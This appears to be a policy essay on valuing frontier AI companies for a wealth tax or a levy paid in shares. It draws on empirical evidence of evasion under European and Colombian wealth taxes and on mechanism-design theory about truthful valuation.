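Sweden taxed personal wealth until 2007. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Seim, 2017) compared what Swedes declared with asset records that the tax agency didn't have. A tax cut of one percentage point would have raised declared wealth by only about 0.1 to 0.3 percent, and understated asset values accounted for about a third of that. The rest also looked like evasion and avoidance. Self-reported wealth clustered just below the tax threshold, while wealth reported by banks and others did not, according to the American Economic Association's *Wealth taxes (and how to evade them)* (2017).

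Colombia's tax gave people a much stronger reason to understate their wealth. In 2010, a Colombian with just under 1 billion pesos (about $521,000) in wealth owed nothing, while one with 1 billion owed 10 million pesos. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation* (Londoño-Vélez and Avila-Mahecha, 2024) compares returns filed before and after the government announced this tax. Taxpayers immediately began to cluster just below the threshold, including some who would otherwise have declared up to 20 percent more.

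They got below the threshold by changing figures that only they reported. Their reported debts rose by 35 percent and their reported business inventories fell by 22 percent, while their bank deposits, listed shares and land stayed about the same. Tax officials described people inventing loans from friends or relatives who were also below the threshold, so that neither side paid the tax. Many taxpayers stayed below the threshold for at least two years after the tax ended, apparently because a sudden rise in their reported wealth would have risked an audit. When the government proposed another tax in September 2013, people began to cluster below its threshold in the returns due the next month, long before the tax started.

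The richest Colombians also hid assets, so assessors could not correct their value. One Panamanian law firm created ten times as many offshore companies, trusts and funds for Colombians after the wealth tax returned in 2002, and owners who set one up in a year with a wealth tax later declared less at home. The richest 0.01 percent were about 40 times as likely to appear in the firm's leaked files as the top 5 percent as a whole.

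In Switzerland the response was far larger, but much of it had nothing to do with valuation. In *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues (2022) found that a cut of one percentage point in a canton's tax rate raised declared wealth by at least 43 percent after six years. They then compared Lucerne, which halved its tax in 2009, with Bern, where a narrow vote had blocked a larger cut. Of the extra wealth declared in Lucerne, 24 percent came from people moving, 21 percent from higher house prices, and at most 6 percent from more saving. The other 49 percent was a rise in the financial assets of people who had not moved. Brülhart and colleagues think these people were mostly declaring money they had previously hidden, since Swiss banks don't report balances to the tax office.

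When the Norwegian municipality of Bø cut its wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 0.35 percent in 2021, the main response was migration, according to the Cato Institute's *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation*. A 2023 working paper of the same title, on a Norwegian reform of this kind, estimates that average taxable wealth rose by 66.6 percent for each percentage point cut, or about a third for a cut the size of Bø's, mainly because rich people moved in. Norway gets its wealth data from third parties, which leaves less room for lying. Ring compared neighboring Norwegian areas where the tax differed and found that households facing a higher wealth tax saved more, and worked more to do so. If that is typical, a wealth tax need not reduce saving.

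| Place | Rise in declared wealth per one-point tax cut | Main response found |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.1 to 0.3 percent | Evasion and avoidance, a third of it understated values |
| Colombia, 2010 | About 2 percent | Inflated debts and understated inventories |
| Switzerland | 43 percent or more | Probably hidden financial assets, then moves and house prices |
| Norway, one municipality | 67 percent | Rich people moving in |

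Some of this spread comes from the methods, since a count of people near a threshold misses anyone who hides money far above it. But none of the four rows shows how owners affect the taxable value of a large private company. Colombia left shares in domestic companies out of the tax. Sweden counted private businesses at 30 percent of net book value until 1990 and then stopped counting them. Swiss offices tax shares in private companies, but the Swiss results don't separate them from other assets. Brülhart and colleagues describe the valuation of these shares as a gray area that is slow to monitor.

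### Low values written into law

Norway counts only a company's net assets, so an owner may need little effort to get a low valuation. In a sample of 7,801 companies, Skar and colleagues found that the median company's official value was 61 percent of what a buyer paid for it. Shareholders then get 20 percent off that value, so the owner of the median company pays tax on roughly half its price. Among companies with no real estate, the median was 28 percent before the reduction.

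About one company in six had an official value of zero. These companies had the lowest incomes and the highest debts, as one would expect of young firms that borrow to pay staff and build products. If a frontier AI company borrowed $50 billion to train a model, the Norwegian rule would cut its official value by nearly that much, because it would count the debt but little of the model. This would happen even if the owners reported everything accurately.

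The rule overvalued about a fifth of the companies. Some of the worst cases were probably sales to relatives at a discounted price, which make an ordinary valuation look excessive. Others may have been companies with assets that earned little.

According to Statistics Norway's *Valuation of unlisted equity in Norway*, low official values may also lead people to put too much money into unlisted companies. Families can divide a company's value between relatives. Mondaq's *How will the valuation of different share classes be affected* describes the governing parties' concern that parents were keeping control through shares with little value, while children or people abroad held the shares with most of the value. In 2023 the parties agreed to look into valuing each share class by its rights. A tax on each share's financial value would also miss the power attached to the founders' special share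 at Anthropic.

In 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's wealth tax violated the constitution's guarantee of equality, because the tax office valued real estate at 1964 prices but cash and securities at current ones. Two equally rich people could therefore owe very different amounts. Germany stopped levying the tax in 1997. In 2006 the court rejected the inheritance tax's use of book values for unlisted shares, which were well below what the shares were worth.

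In 2009, Parliament replaced the method with a formula based on past earnings, but it wasn't much better. Skar and colleagues cite research by Jens Müller and Caren Sureth, who tested both methods on listed companies. The median valuation was about 50 percent below the market price under the old method and 40 percent below under the new one, but the new method also produced more extreme overvaluations.

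A levy that valued Anthropic at its share price and OpenAI from its accounts would repeat the inconsistency that ended the German tax. US courts would be less likely to strike down the levy, because the Supreme Court rarely overturns economic laws on grounds of equality. But Anthropic's shareholders would still have a good political argument against it.

### Two prices for the same company

American start-ups regularly set a lower price on their employees' shares than on the shares they sell to investors. Many pay employees partly in options, which are worth more when the exercise price is low. But under Section 409A of the tax code, which Congress added in 2004, an employee whose exercise price is set below the share's fair market value can owe income tax early, plus an extra 20 percent tax and interest. Companies therefore want the lowest exercise price that won't trigger these taxes.

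The rule makes that price easy to find. If a company gets an independent appraisal, it can rely on the result for up to twelve months unless something important changes. The IRS can challenge the figure only by showing that the appraisal was "grossly unreasonable". The company chooses and pays the appraiser and supplies the forecasts. Only the IRS wants a higher figure, and it takes no part in the appraisal.

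Much of the difference between the two prices is legitimate, because staff usually get common shares, worth $7 each in the 100-share company when the investor paid $10. If the appraiser also takes 30 percent off because the shares are hard to sell, the option price falls to $4.90, less than half of what the investor just paid. As a rough check, common shares in the unicorns Gornall and Strebulaev studied were worth about 64 percent of the newest share's price on average. An appraiser who values common shares at 30 percent of that price must therefore justify a very large discount for the difficulty of selling.

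This check is weaker than it looks, since 64 percent comes from a model too. The figure can be compared with a market price only when the company goes public. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission then often ask why the company granted options shortly beforehand at a price far below the offering price. A company that has let employees sell common shares to investors at the preferred price, as OpenAI planned to do at $852 billion, would have trouble explaining a tax valuation at a third of that price.

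### Dell and the Delaware courts

In a tax case, only the owner has a strong personal interest in the figure. The two sides are more evenly matched in Delaware's courts, where shareholders who oppose a buyout can ask a judge to set the "fair value" of their shares. The shareholders want a high figure, the buyer wants a low one, and both can afford excellent experts.

Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake bought the computer maker Dell in 2013 for $13.75 a share, or about $25 billion. Some shareholders went to court, arguing that this was too little. Their expert valued a share at $28.61, and the company's expert valued it at $12.68. Both were eminent academics, and both forecast Dell's cash flows and converted them into a present value. Their valuations differed by a factor of 2.3, or around $28 billion for the whole company. In 2016 the trial judge made his own calculation of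 $17.62, 28 percent above the price the shareholders had received. He thought investors were focusing on short-term results and undervaluing Dell's expensive move into new businesses.

Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the decision in December 2017. It found no good evidence that the market had misunderstood Dell, and said the judge should have given heavy weight to the share price and the deal price because the company had many informed investors and other buyers had had a chance to bid more. A few months earlier, the court had criticized a similar calculation in the case of DFC Global, a lender. In 2019 the court valued the network company Aruba at $19.10 a share, which was the deal price of $24.67 minus the gains the buyer expected from combining the two businesses.

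The Delaware judges turned to prices because capable experts had failed to agree on a value. But Dell's shares had traded daily, and a buyer had paid for the whole company. An unlisted AI company has neither a daily share price nor a sale price, only the prices set in its funding rounds.

The trial judge's worry applies to frontier AI companies too, since they are spending heavily on something new. For them, the main argument for using a price is that expert valuations are worse. If two experts disagreed about an AI company as much as the experts did about Dell, one might value it at $800 billion and the other at $1.8 trillion, so a 5 percent levy would be $40 billion or $90 billion.

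### Why the errors run one way

In Delaware court cases, each side's expert exaggerates, but the judge sees both estimates. By contrast, an estate, a Colombian business owner or a start-up supplies the figures and picks the appraiser, and an official sees the result much later, if at all. Discounts are a convenient way to lower a valuation because no particular percentage is plainly false. Outdated values also help owners when prices are rising. The German tax was using values from 1964, and an American option appraisal can stay in use for a year if the company doesn't raise money during that time.

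Even a formula that is right on average loses tax revenue if only the owner can reject it. Denmark changed its inheritance and gift tax in 2025 so that heirs to many companies have a legal right to use a standard formula, even if it gives less than market value. If it gives more, they can use the market value instead. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and the formula is equally likely to give $50 million or $150 million. An heir who picks the lower figure would declare either $50 million or $100 million, an average of $75 million, so a quarter of the tax base is lost legally. A majority of a Danish expert committee had opposed such a right because they thought no standard formula could be reliable enough. They had found that only a tenth of the formula's valuations came within 20 percent of the sale price.

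### Remedies that worked

Taxpayers in Sweden and Colombia misreported mainly what nobody else reported, which supports the usual advice to get the figures from someone other than the owner. But Saez and Seim (2025), in *Wealth Tax Enforcement in Sweden*, found that third-party reports alone had surprisingly little effect. When Swedish banks began to report balances and securities in 1986, the number of taxpayers between the tax threshold and twice that level rose by less than 10 percent.

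What people had to write on the form mattered more. From 1994, Swedes with wealth below the threshold no longer had to fill in the wealth section. The number of taxpayers just above the threshold immediately fell by about half, and the total number of wealth taxpayers by 22 percent, although banks still reported these people's assets to the tax office. In 1997 the office began printing the banks' figures on the returns of anyone whose reported wealth was over the threshold. The number just above it doubled at once, and the total rose by almost 20 percent. Many people seem willing to leave a box empty but not to replace a correct figure with a false one. The effect almost vanished above twice the threshold, which was only about $200,000, so we can't learn much about billionaires from Saez and Seim.

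Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and colleagues (2024) found in *Tax Design, Information, and Elasticities* that when France let less wealthy taxpayers give fewer details about their wealth, the wealth they declared grew about 20 percent more slowly each year. The incomes that employers and banks reported for them didn't change, so they probably had not become poorer.

Hidden assets require a different approach. *Can Wealth Taxation Work in Developing Countries?* (Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha, 2019) reports that when Colombia offered evaders a way to come forward, 40 percent of the richest 0.01 percent did so. Switzerland tries to reward honesty by withholding 35 percent of interest and dividends and returning it to people who declare the asset. For a rich person who would pay 34 percent income tax and 0.5 percent wealth tax, declaring saves 1 percent of the asset's yield but costs 0.5 percent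 of its value, so it saves money only if the asset yields more than 50 percent a year.

Nobody seems to have tested a ban on discounts in a tax, since the American rules proposed in 2016 never took effect. The closest example is Delaware, where the Supreme Court has barred minority discounts in appraisal lawsuits since 1989. Judges value the whole company and give each share a proportional part of that value. The two sides no longer argue about how much less a small holding is worth, but the experts in the Dell case still disagreed by $28 billion about the value of the company.

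### A dozen very visible companies

Much of the evidence on evasion hardly applies to a company worth a trillion dollars. Its founders won't get below a tax threshold by inventing a loan from a relative, and tax authorities can confirm who owns what from the share register and a few large investors. If the tax falls on the company itself, owners can't avoid it by hiding their shares offshore or moving away. A tax on the founders would be easier to escape, particularly a state tax like Proposition 40, since Swiss and Norwegian taxpayers moved to avoid much smaller sums. A federal tax would still apply to American citizens who moved abroad, unless they gave up their citizenship.

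The tax office would also audit every return, so the chance of a correction would be far above the 1 or 2 percent that encourages ordinary evaders. But to penalize an owner for a low valuation, the tax office would first have to establish the correct value. In a dispute like Dell's, it would have to persuade a court that the company was worth $1.8 trillion rather than the owner's $800 billion. If the court settled on $1.2 trillion, the owner's figure would be 67 percent of the official one, just high enough to avoid a penalty under the estate tax rule.

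Barring discounts matters more for companies this large, and is easy to write into law. If every shareholder in a trillion-dollar company claimed a 30 percent discount, a 5 percent tax would raise $35 billion instead of $50 billion.

The Swedish experience suggests a further rule that nobody has tried on companies. The law could make a frontier AI company file every valuation it has given to investors, lenders, insurers and option appraisers in the past year. The tax office would print the highest on the return, and the company would have to explain in writing why that figure was wrong. A founder's appraiser could still argue for a lower figure but couldn't ignore the others. Companies would have a reason to avoid producing high valuations before the tax date, so the reporting period would have to be longer than the debate in Congress.

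Legislators, not appraisers, made the largest reductions in these cases. Sweden dropped private businesses from its tax base, Colombia excluded domestic shares, and Denmark gave heirs the choice of the lower figure. Companies that stand to save tens of billions of dollars would have good reason to focus on the wording of the law. The unlisted company with $100 billion of book value and an $852 billion funding round is an example. A clause like Denmark's would look like a technicality, but the right to use book value would cut the company's bill under a 5 percent levy from $43 billion to $5 billion.

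## What mechanism design proves about truthful valuation

If lawmakers banned discounts, printed the highest known valuation on every return and removed every favorable clause, owners would look for the next weakness. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that tries to find such weaknesses before a rule takes effect. Economists in this field assume that each party knows something the others don't and will use it selfishly, and they look for rules that still produce a good result. Some of the field's best-known theorems prove that in certain situations no incentive compatible rule, meaning one that makes honesty in each party's interest, can produce that result.

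Because of the "revelation principle", researchers don't have to check every possible tax, auction and negotiation one at a time. Suppose that in some complicated negotiation, a founder who values a company at $900 billion does best by demanding $1,100 billion. A trusted broker could ask the founder for the true value in private, work out that the best demand is $1,100 billion, and make that demand for the founder. The founder has no reason to lie to the broker, because the broker would then bargain badly. So any result that people can reach by bluffing can also be reached under a rule that rewards honesty, which means that bargaining can't produce a result that every such rule fails to produce.

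### Why a negotiated price can fail

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied the sale of one object by one seller to one buyer. Each side knows only its own value for the object, the two values are independent, and both sides are risk-neutral. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if the ranges of possible values overlap, any rule under which the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and both sides expect to gain by taking part, requires an outsider to add money.

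The proof calculates how much it costs to get a buyer and a seller to report their true values. Suppose the government wants to buy a 5 percent stake in an AI company, and the stake is worth $40 billion to the owner and $60 billion to the government. The government will understate its value if that lowers the price it pays, so a rule designed to get truthful reports can charge it the owner's reported value, $40 billion. The owner will overstate its value if that raises the price it receives, so the rule can pay it the government's reported value, $60 billion. Neither side then gains by lying, but the rule pays out $20 billion more than it collects. Myerson and Satterthwaite's "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading" shows that, on average, no other truthful and voluntary rule costs less if it must make the sale whenever the government values the stake more than the owner does.

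If each side's value for the stake is equally likely to be anything from $25 billion to $75 billion, the average shortfall is $8.3 billion, which equals the two sides' combined average gain from trading. The government can't solve this by covering the shortfall itself, since it would just be paying more for the stake.

Without a subsidy, the best possible rule in this example completes the sale only if the government values the stake at least $12.5 billion more than the owner does. One way to achieve this is for both sides to name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the offer is above the demand. An owner who values the stake at $45 billion then does best to demand $50.8 billion, and a government that values it at $55 billion does best to offer $49.2 billion. The deal fails, although it would have created $10 billion of value. About 44 percent of worthwhile deals fail this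 way, but they are the ones that would have created the least value, so the two sides still get 84 percent of the possible gains.

A government that is willing to subsidize deals can limit its worst loss. *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) gives a rule that cuts the largest possible shortfall in this example from $50 billion to $12.5 billion without raising the average shortfall. Both sides still expect to gain when they join, but one may end up with a loss.

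The theorem matters much less for taxes, because a tax isn't voluntary. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that efficient, self-financing rules that get people to report honestly already existed for cases where some people may expect to lose. Self-assessment is also compulsory, since the owner can't refuse to name a price.

Some of the theorem's other assumptions may not hold for AI companies either. According to Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects how much they care about money. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company might well accept a lower price in exchange for certainty. Ordinary negotiation over a stake may therefore go better than the theorem suggests.

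### When the state already owns part of the company

The buyer and seller in that theorem know which side they are on, so they know which way to exaggerate. Someone who owns half of a company and might either buy the other half or sell their own doesn't know. Overstating the value makes them pay too much if they buy, and understating it gives them too little if they sell. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, prove that an honest, voluntary and self-financing rule can therefore exist for partners who are splitting up, as long as no partner owns too much. Such a rule always exists when the partners have equal shares, and never when one of them owns the whole company.

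With two partners whose values are drawn from the same uniform range, the larger share can be at most 79 percent. A government with 5 percent facing a single owner with 95 percent is outside that limit and would need at least 21 percent. The half stake in the Sanders bill would qualify. A large public stake is therefore easier to sell back at a fair price than a small one, which is a slightly odd advantage.

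The rule that works for a larger share of up to 79 percent is complicated, because larger shareholders need payments in advance and the designer must know how likely each possible value is. In a simple auction, the partners submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder buys out the other at a price based on the bids. This auction works only if the larger share is at most 57.7 percent, because it treats both partners as if they owned half.

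Both results assume that either partner might want the whole company. If everyone knows the government would never buy, it is just a seller, and the other partner can safely bid low.

The buy-or-sell clause has a similar problem. It gave the owner a reason to name the true value when officials knew what the company was worth, but Cramton and colleagues note that the person naming the price generally won't do so when the other side's value is private. Suppose two partners each own half of a company. The first values the whole company at $800 billion and thinks the second's value is equally likely to be anything from $500 billion to $1,500 billion. The second will probably buy, so the first does best to name a price above their own value, $900 billion. If the second partner values the company at $850 billion, the second will sell, and the first will get the company despite valuing it less.

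A government might want to adjust its share of a company while both sides remain owners. *The Multi-BMBY Mechanism* (2023) describes truthful rules for doing this in private companies, but only under a weaker definition of efficiency.

Another solution is to bring in more traders. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) study how private information matters less as a market grows in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*. Cramton and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work, which found that six traders on each side captured 99.31 percent of the possible gains when values were uniformly distributed. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem is therefore a concern for a government negotiating with OpenAI, but hardly for one buying Anthropic shares on the exchange.

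### When insiders know more

The results so far assume private values, meaning that each side has its own reasons for valuing the company and wouldn't change its mind on learning the other's. That is unrealistic for an AI company, because if the staff know that the next model is a disappointment, the company is worth less to everybody. Moldovanu's survey of research on such cases, *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, finds that unequal information then becomes a major obstacle to a fair split, whereas with private values the main obstacle is unequal shares.

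In the economist George Akerlof's 1970 used car example, a seller knows whether the car is a lemon, and a buyer doesn't. Buyers offer the price of an average car, so owners of good cars won't sell, and buyers become even more suspicious of the cars that remain.

Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, calculate how much trade still happens when the informed seller names the price. In one example, the object is equally likely to be of low or high quality. Sellers of good objects want to show their quality by asking a high price, but sellers of bad ones can copy them. The good sellers must therefore ask enough to make copying unprofitable, and they lose some sales. Buyers and sellers together still get two thirds of the possible gains, although in the worst outcome they get only an eighth.

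In Durvasula and Roughgarden's other example, the seller occasionally gets bad news that the buyer can't see. Buyers may believe that anyone willing to sell has had bad news, and this belief can sustain itself because sellers with good news then don't sell. If the chance of bad news is 10 percent, trade in this situation produces at most 1 percent of the possible gains. The same market can produce better outcomes, but they aren't guaranteed.

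This weakens the threat that is supposed to keep a self-assessing owner honest. Suppose an owner declares a value of $1,000 billion and may change it at any time, as Posner and Weyl suggest. The owner then gets private news that is equally likely to make the company worth $1,300 billion or $700 billion. An owner with good news should raise the price, but one with bad news might leave it alone and hope for a buyer. An outsider who pays $1,000 billion may therefore get a company worth $700 billion. Even a buyer who could raise that value by 20 percent would lose $160 billion.

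Owners with good news can exploit this fear by leaving their price at $1,000 billion as well. The same buyer breaks even only if at least two in nine of the companies offered at that price are worth $1,300 billion. If the share is smaller, the buyer stays away, and the owners with good news can understate their company's value by $300 billion without losing it. Since an owner's best declaration depends on the chance that a buyer appears, fear of lemons would lower declarations even among owners with nothing to hide.

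Published accounts would reduce the problem without the security risk of an inspection, but a buyer would learn about OpenAI's revenue and debts from them, not about a failed training run last week.

### Payments that depend on results

Nobody needs to know the true value in advance if the payment adjusts to it later. Robert Hansen showed in 1985 that such payments can also raise more money in an auction. Suppose a government auctions a site for a data center. Two companies would each have to invest $50 million, and they expect gross returns of $170 million and $150 million. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the loser's bid, so each company does best by bidding its true value.

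| | Stronger company | Weaker company | What the winner pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest affordable cash bid | $120 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Highest affordable share of returns | 70.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% of $170 million = $113.3 million |

The weaker company's bid sets the percentage, but the government receives that percentage of the stronger company's returns. The winner's profit therefore falls from $20 million to $6.7 million. The $20 million comes from the winner's advantage over its rival, which the government can't see, and payment in shares gives most of that money to the public.

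*Bidding with Securities*, by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, extends the argument to other kinds of payment. In their example, two bidders compete for a project that requires an investment of 100, and its value after that cost is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 110. A fully informed government could collect 80 on average. A cash auction raises 50, debt raises barely more, and shares raise 58.65. Call options, which include warrants, raise about 74.5. The more steeply the payment rises with success, the more the government collects. This is the theoretical case for warrants over plain shares when several companies compete for something the government controls.

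If bidders can choose how to pay, however, they choose cash, or debt if they have no cash. A strong company prefers cash because the payment doesn't grow with its success, and because cash is a cheaper way to prove its strength. DeMarzo and colleagues show that the government then gets the lowest revenue of any method they consider. A law that lets AI companies choose between cash and shares would probably have the same problem, because the most confident owners would pay cash.

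Little of this applies to a levy in kind, because the law sets the percentage and nobody bids. The theorem is more useful if the government sells AI companies something, such as land, electricity or a license.

The first drawback of payments that depend on results is that they weaken effort. The data center's owner keeps a third of its returns, so another dollar of investment has to bring back $3 to be worthwhile. Owners who pay all of a new cost and keep 95 percent of the result need only $1.05. DeMarzo and colleagues mention US oil leases with royalties so high that the winners left the fields undeveloped. *Bidding and Drilling under Uncertainty* (Bhattacharya, Ordin and Roberts, 2022) found that in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, this kind of hidden effort changes how auction designs rank by revenue.

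In 1987, the economist Jacques Crémer proposed getting around this by refunding the winner's costs and taking nearly all the returns. If the government refunded 99 percent of the $50 million and took 99 percent of the returns, the winner would make $1.2 million by building the data center. But a winner who took the refund and built nothing would make $49.5 million, unless officials could check where the money went.

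Bidding in shares can also let the wrong company win. *Bidding with Securities* (2009), a comment on the earlier paper with the same title, reverses that paper's ranking by assuming that higher returns need more investment. Suppose one company invests $50 million to get $170 million, and another invests $150 million to get $290 million. The second company's project is better because it makes a profit of $140 million instead of $120 million. It wins a cash auction and pays the first company's bid of $120 million. In a share auction, it can offer only 48 percent of its returns, so the first company wins and pays 48 percent of $170 million, or $82 million. This objection is serious for AI because the companies with the biggest plans need the most computing power.

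Another problem is that owners can hide the results. *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification* (Ball and Pekkarinen, 2024) assumes that only the winning bidder sees its income and that audits cost money. The best rule is then a royalty with a cap on the total payment, and the government audits a company only if the company claims to owe less than the cap. Private contracts often use capped royalties. When the medical company Cardiva bought a business in 2017, it agreed to pay a 5 percent royalty on certain products, up to $7.5 million.

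A maximum would be a bad fit for a public claim on frontier AI, because most of the expected value comes from the rare case in which a company becomes enormously valuable. But Ball and Pekkarinen show that the maximum should rise as audits get cheaper. Even a very thorough audit costs almost nothing compared with a stake worth tens of billions, so the government could set the maximum high enough that it hardly matters.

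### When investors know the state is watching the price

A market price can become less accurate because officials use it. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott's *Market-Based Corrective Actions* studies people, such as bank supervisors, who act on share prices. Investors anticipate the action, and the price changes to reflect it.

Suppose a healthy bank is worth $100 billion and a failing one $60 billion, and a rescue adds $40 billion to a failing bank. The supervisor knows only the share price. If a failing bank trades at $60 billion, the supervisor rescues it, so investors should have paid $100 billion. If it trades at $100 billion, the supervisor leaves it alone, so investors should have paid $60 billion, and neither price can be right. A supervisor with some independent information can tell whether a price of $100 billion comes from good health or an expected rescue. Bond and colleagues conclude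 that the market's information and the supervisor's own complement each other, which is a reason to keep some assessors even when a company is listed.

A simple percentage tax does much less damage. If a company is worth $1,050 billion before a 5 percent levy on its market value, investors who expect the levy will pay $1,000 billion for it. The levy is $50 billion, and officials can add it back to find the original value. The problem arises if the levy applies only to companies with a market value of at least $1,000 billion. A company worth $1,020 billion before tax then has no price consistent with the tax it would owe. If it trades at $1,020 billion, it owes $51 billion, which brings its value below the threshold. If it trades below the threshold, it owes nothing and is worth $1,020 billion. The same is true of every company worth between $1,000 billion and $1,050 billion before tax, so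 a threshold based on price would make prices least useful near the threshold, where the tax office most needs them.

The other danger is that investors stop looking for information. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, point out that speculators may trade less on what they know if the state reacts to the price. Suppose an investor discovers that a company is worth $100 billion less than people think and bets against its shares. If the falling price leads the government to grant $60 billion of tax relief, the investor gains only from a $40 billion fall. Under a flat 5 percent levy, the same discovery would still move the price by about $95 billion. A promise to help companies whose prices fall could therefore do much more harm than a levy on prices, which does little.

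*Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, the later version of that paper by Bond and Goldstein, argues that governments should sometimes limit transparency. For a levy, that could mean picking the valuation dates by lottery after they have passed, so traders can't know in advance which day's price to manipulate.

### Paying rivals to tell the truth

In theory, a government can also get owners to report their true valuations at no cost to itself. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) showed that if bidders know something about each other, the seller can often earn as much as if it knew everyone's value. The seller does this by attaching to each bidder's report a bet on what the others will report.

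Suppose OpenAI and a rival are each worth either $500 billion or $1,500 billion, and their values match 80 percent of the time. A 5 percent tax is $25 billion or $75 billion, so a company that falsely reports the low value saves $50 billion. To deter this, the law requires any company that reports the low value to take a bet. The company receives $17 billion if its rival also reports low and pays $68 billion if the rival reports high. An honest company breaks even on average, because 80 percent of $17 billion equals 20 percent of $68 billion. A company that lies faces the reverse odds and loses $51 billion on average, slightly more than it saves in tax.

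The rule breaks down easily. If the values match only 60 percent of the time, a company must stand to win $100 billion or lose $150 billion on the bet, and at 51 percent the amounts are $1,225 billion and $1,275 billion. Officials would have to know the percentage but would have only a handful of companies to estimate it from. Even at 80 percent, an honest company worth $500 billion would owe $93 billion in tax and lost bets one time in five.

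*Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) recalls an earlier proof that the full-extraction result fails when bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is generally impossible if nobody may lose money after the fact. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that the result also depends on a special assumption about beliefs. If a $500 billion company and a $1,500 billion company both thought their rival equally likely to be worth either amount, no bet on the rival's value could distinguish the two. Ball and Pekkarinen call these rules unrealistic.

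The companies could also collude. If each is worth $1,500 billion and both report low, each saves $50 billion in tax and wins $17 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed, the bet could depend on its share price instead of its report, which would prevent this collusion but not solve the other problems.

A less ambitious version would pay investors, suppliers or rivals for good predictions. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025), people earn more when they correctly predict a summary of what others report, which encourages them to gather information. The organizer doesn't need to know in advance how likely each answer is. But the people who know most about OpenAI are mostly its shareholders and staff, who all benefit from a low valuation. If they all reported the same low figure, they could easily predict each other's reports.

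### Which method is hardest to manipulate

The ratings below are based on these results and on how owners have behaved under real taxes. They are judgments because no single theorem covers all four methods.

| Method | Who can manipulate it, and how | What it costs them | Resistance if unlisted | Resistance if listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor or formula | Owners, through the figures they supply and the appraisers they pay; lobbyists, through the wording | Fees, and perhaps a penalty | Weak | Fair, if the assessor must explain any gap from the share price |
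| Market price | The company and a few chosen investors, through the terms and date of a round; large traders, if listed | Little in a private round; possible trading losses and prosecution on an exchange | Weak | Strong, if averaged over months |
| Owner's declaration | Owners, by declaring a low value when buyers are scarce or afraid of a lemon | A small risk of losing the company cheaply | Weak; fair if investors can buy a slice | Adds little |
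| Shares or waiting | Owners, by moving value out of the company or delaying a sale | They must really move the assets, and other shareholders may sue | Fair | Fair to strong |

An owner who persuades an assessor to take $100 billion off a company's value saves $5 billion under a 5 percent tax, without changing the company. If the state instead takes 5 percent of the shares, the owner has to move $100 billion of real value out of the company to save the same amount, and every other investor has reason to object. This is the main reason to prefer a levy paid in shares for unlisted companies. But if the state takes half of the shares, moving out $100 billion saves $50 billion, and owners would accept far more trouble and legal risk for that.

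For a listed company, a cash levy on an average share price is at least as hard to manipulate, and it doesn't make the state a shareholder.

Several of the assumptions behind these theorems don't hold for frontier AI companies. The companies' values are neither private nor independent, because insiders know things that matter to every buyer and the values move together. This weakens self-assessment the most. There are also too few possible buyers for the auction results to apply to a whole company. Most of the models treat a company's value as fixed, but a large levy would change how much owners invest.

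The models also assume that the government keeps its word. An owner who honestly declares a value of $1 trillion this year shows Congress how much it could tax next year, and might understate the value for that reason alone. Taking shares instead of taxes doesn't remove this problem, because Congress could always take more shares.

If OpenAI goes public, officials could test several ways of valuing it. Before the listing, they could record an assessor's valuation, the latest funding-round price, the appraisal for staff options and the result of a small auction of common shares, then compare each with the average share price over the first six months of trading. They could already compare Anthropic's past appraisals with its funding-round prices. One or two companies are too few to show which method is most accurate, but a method that was off by half both times would be hard to defend.

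Self-assessment needs to be tested in a laboratory experiment with informed owners and only one or two possible buyers, the situation that is most dangerous in theory. For a levy in kind, we lack evidence on how much value owners would move out of a company before the state took its shares. If an assessor's figure is typically a third too low, the levy in kind collects more than a tax on that figure unless owners move out more than a third of the company's value.

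## Whether a public valuation or stake endorses the company

A levy paid in shares is harder to manipulate than a tax based on an assessor's valuation, but it makes the state a part-owner, which some people will take as an endorsement. They could conclude that the company's price is right, that the government would rescue it if it ran out of money, or that its products are safe and officials approve of its conduct. Investors care most about the price, lenders about a rescue, and a hospital choosing an AI model about safety. A government can encourage one of these beliefs without the others. Before 2008, for example, lenders expected the US government to rescue the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although it owned no shares in either.

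### What people could read into each method

The main risk of an assessor-based valuation is that it endorses the price. A company could tell investors that the tax office agrees it is worth $852 billion, even if the office only copied the figure from the last funding round. An assessment can also undermine the price. If officials examined OpenAI's private accounts and valued it at $400 billion while it was trying to raise money at $1.25 trillion, investors would want to know what the officials had seen. The company might then fail to raise the money and become less valuable as a result.

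The Federal Reserve published judgments of this kind in May 2009, when it announced how much more capital each of 19 large banks would need to survive a worse recession. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) found that investors had already worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and that share prices fell at banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls. A tax formula is unlikely to cause such a reaction, because anyone can see how it works. Norway's official values are often far below what buyers pay, and this doesn't deter them.

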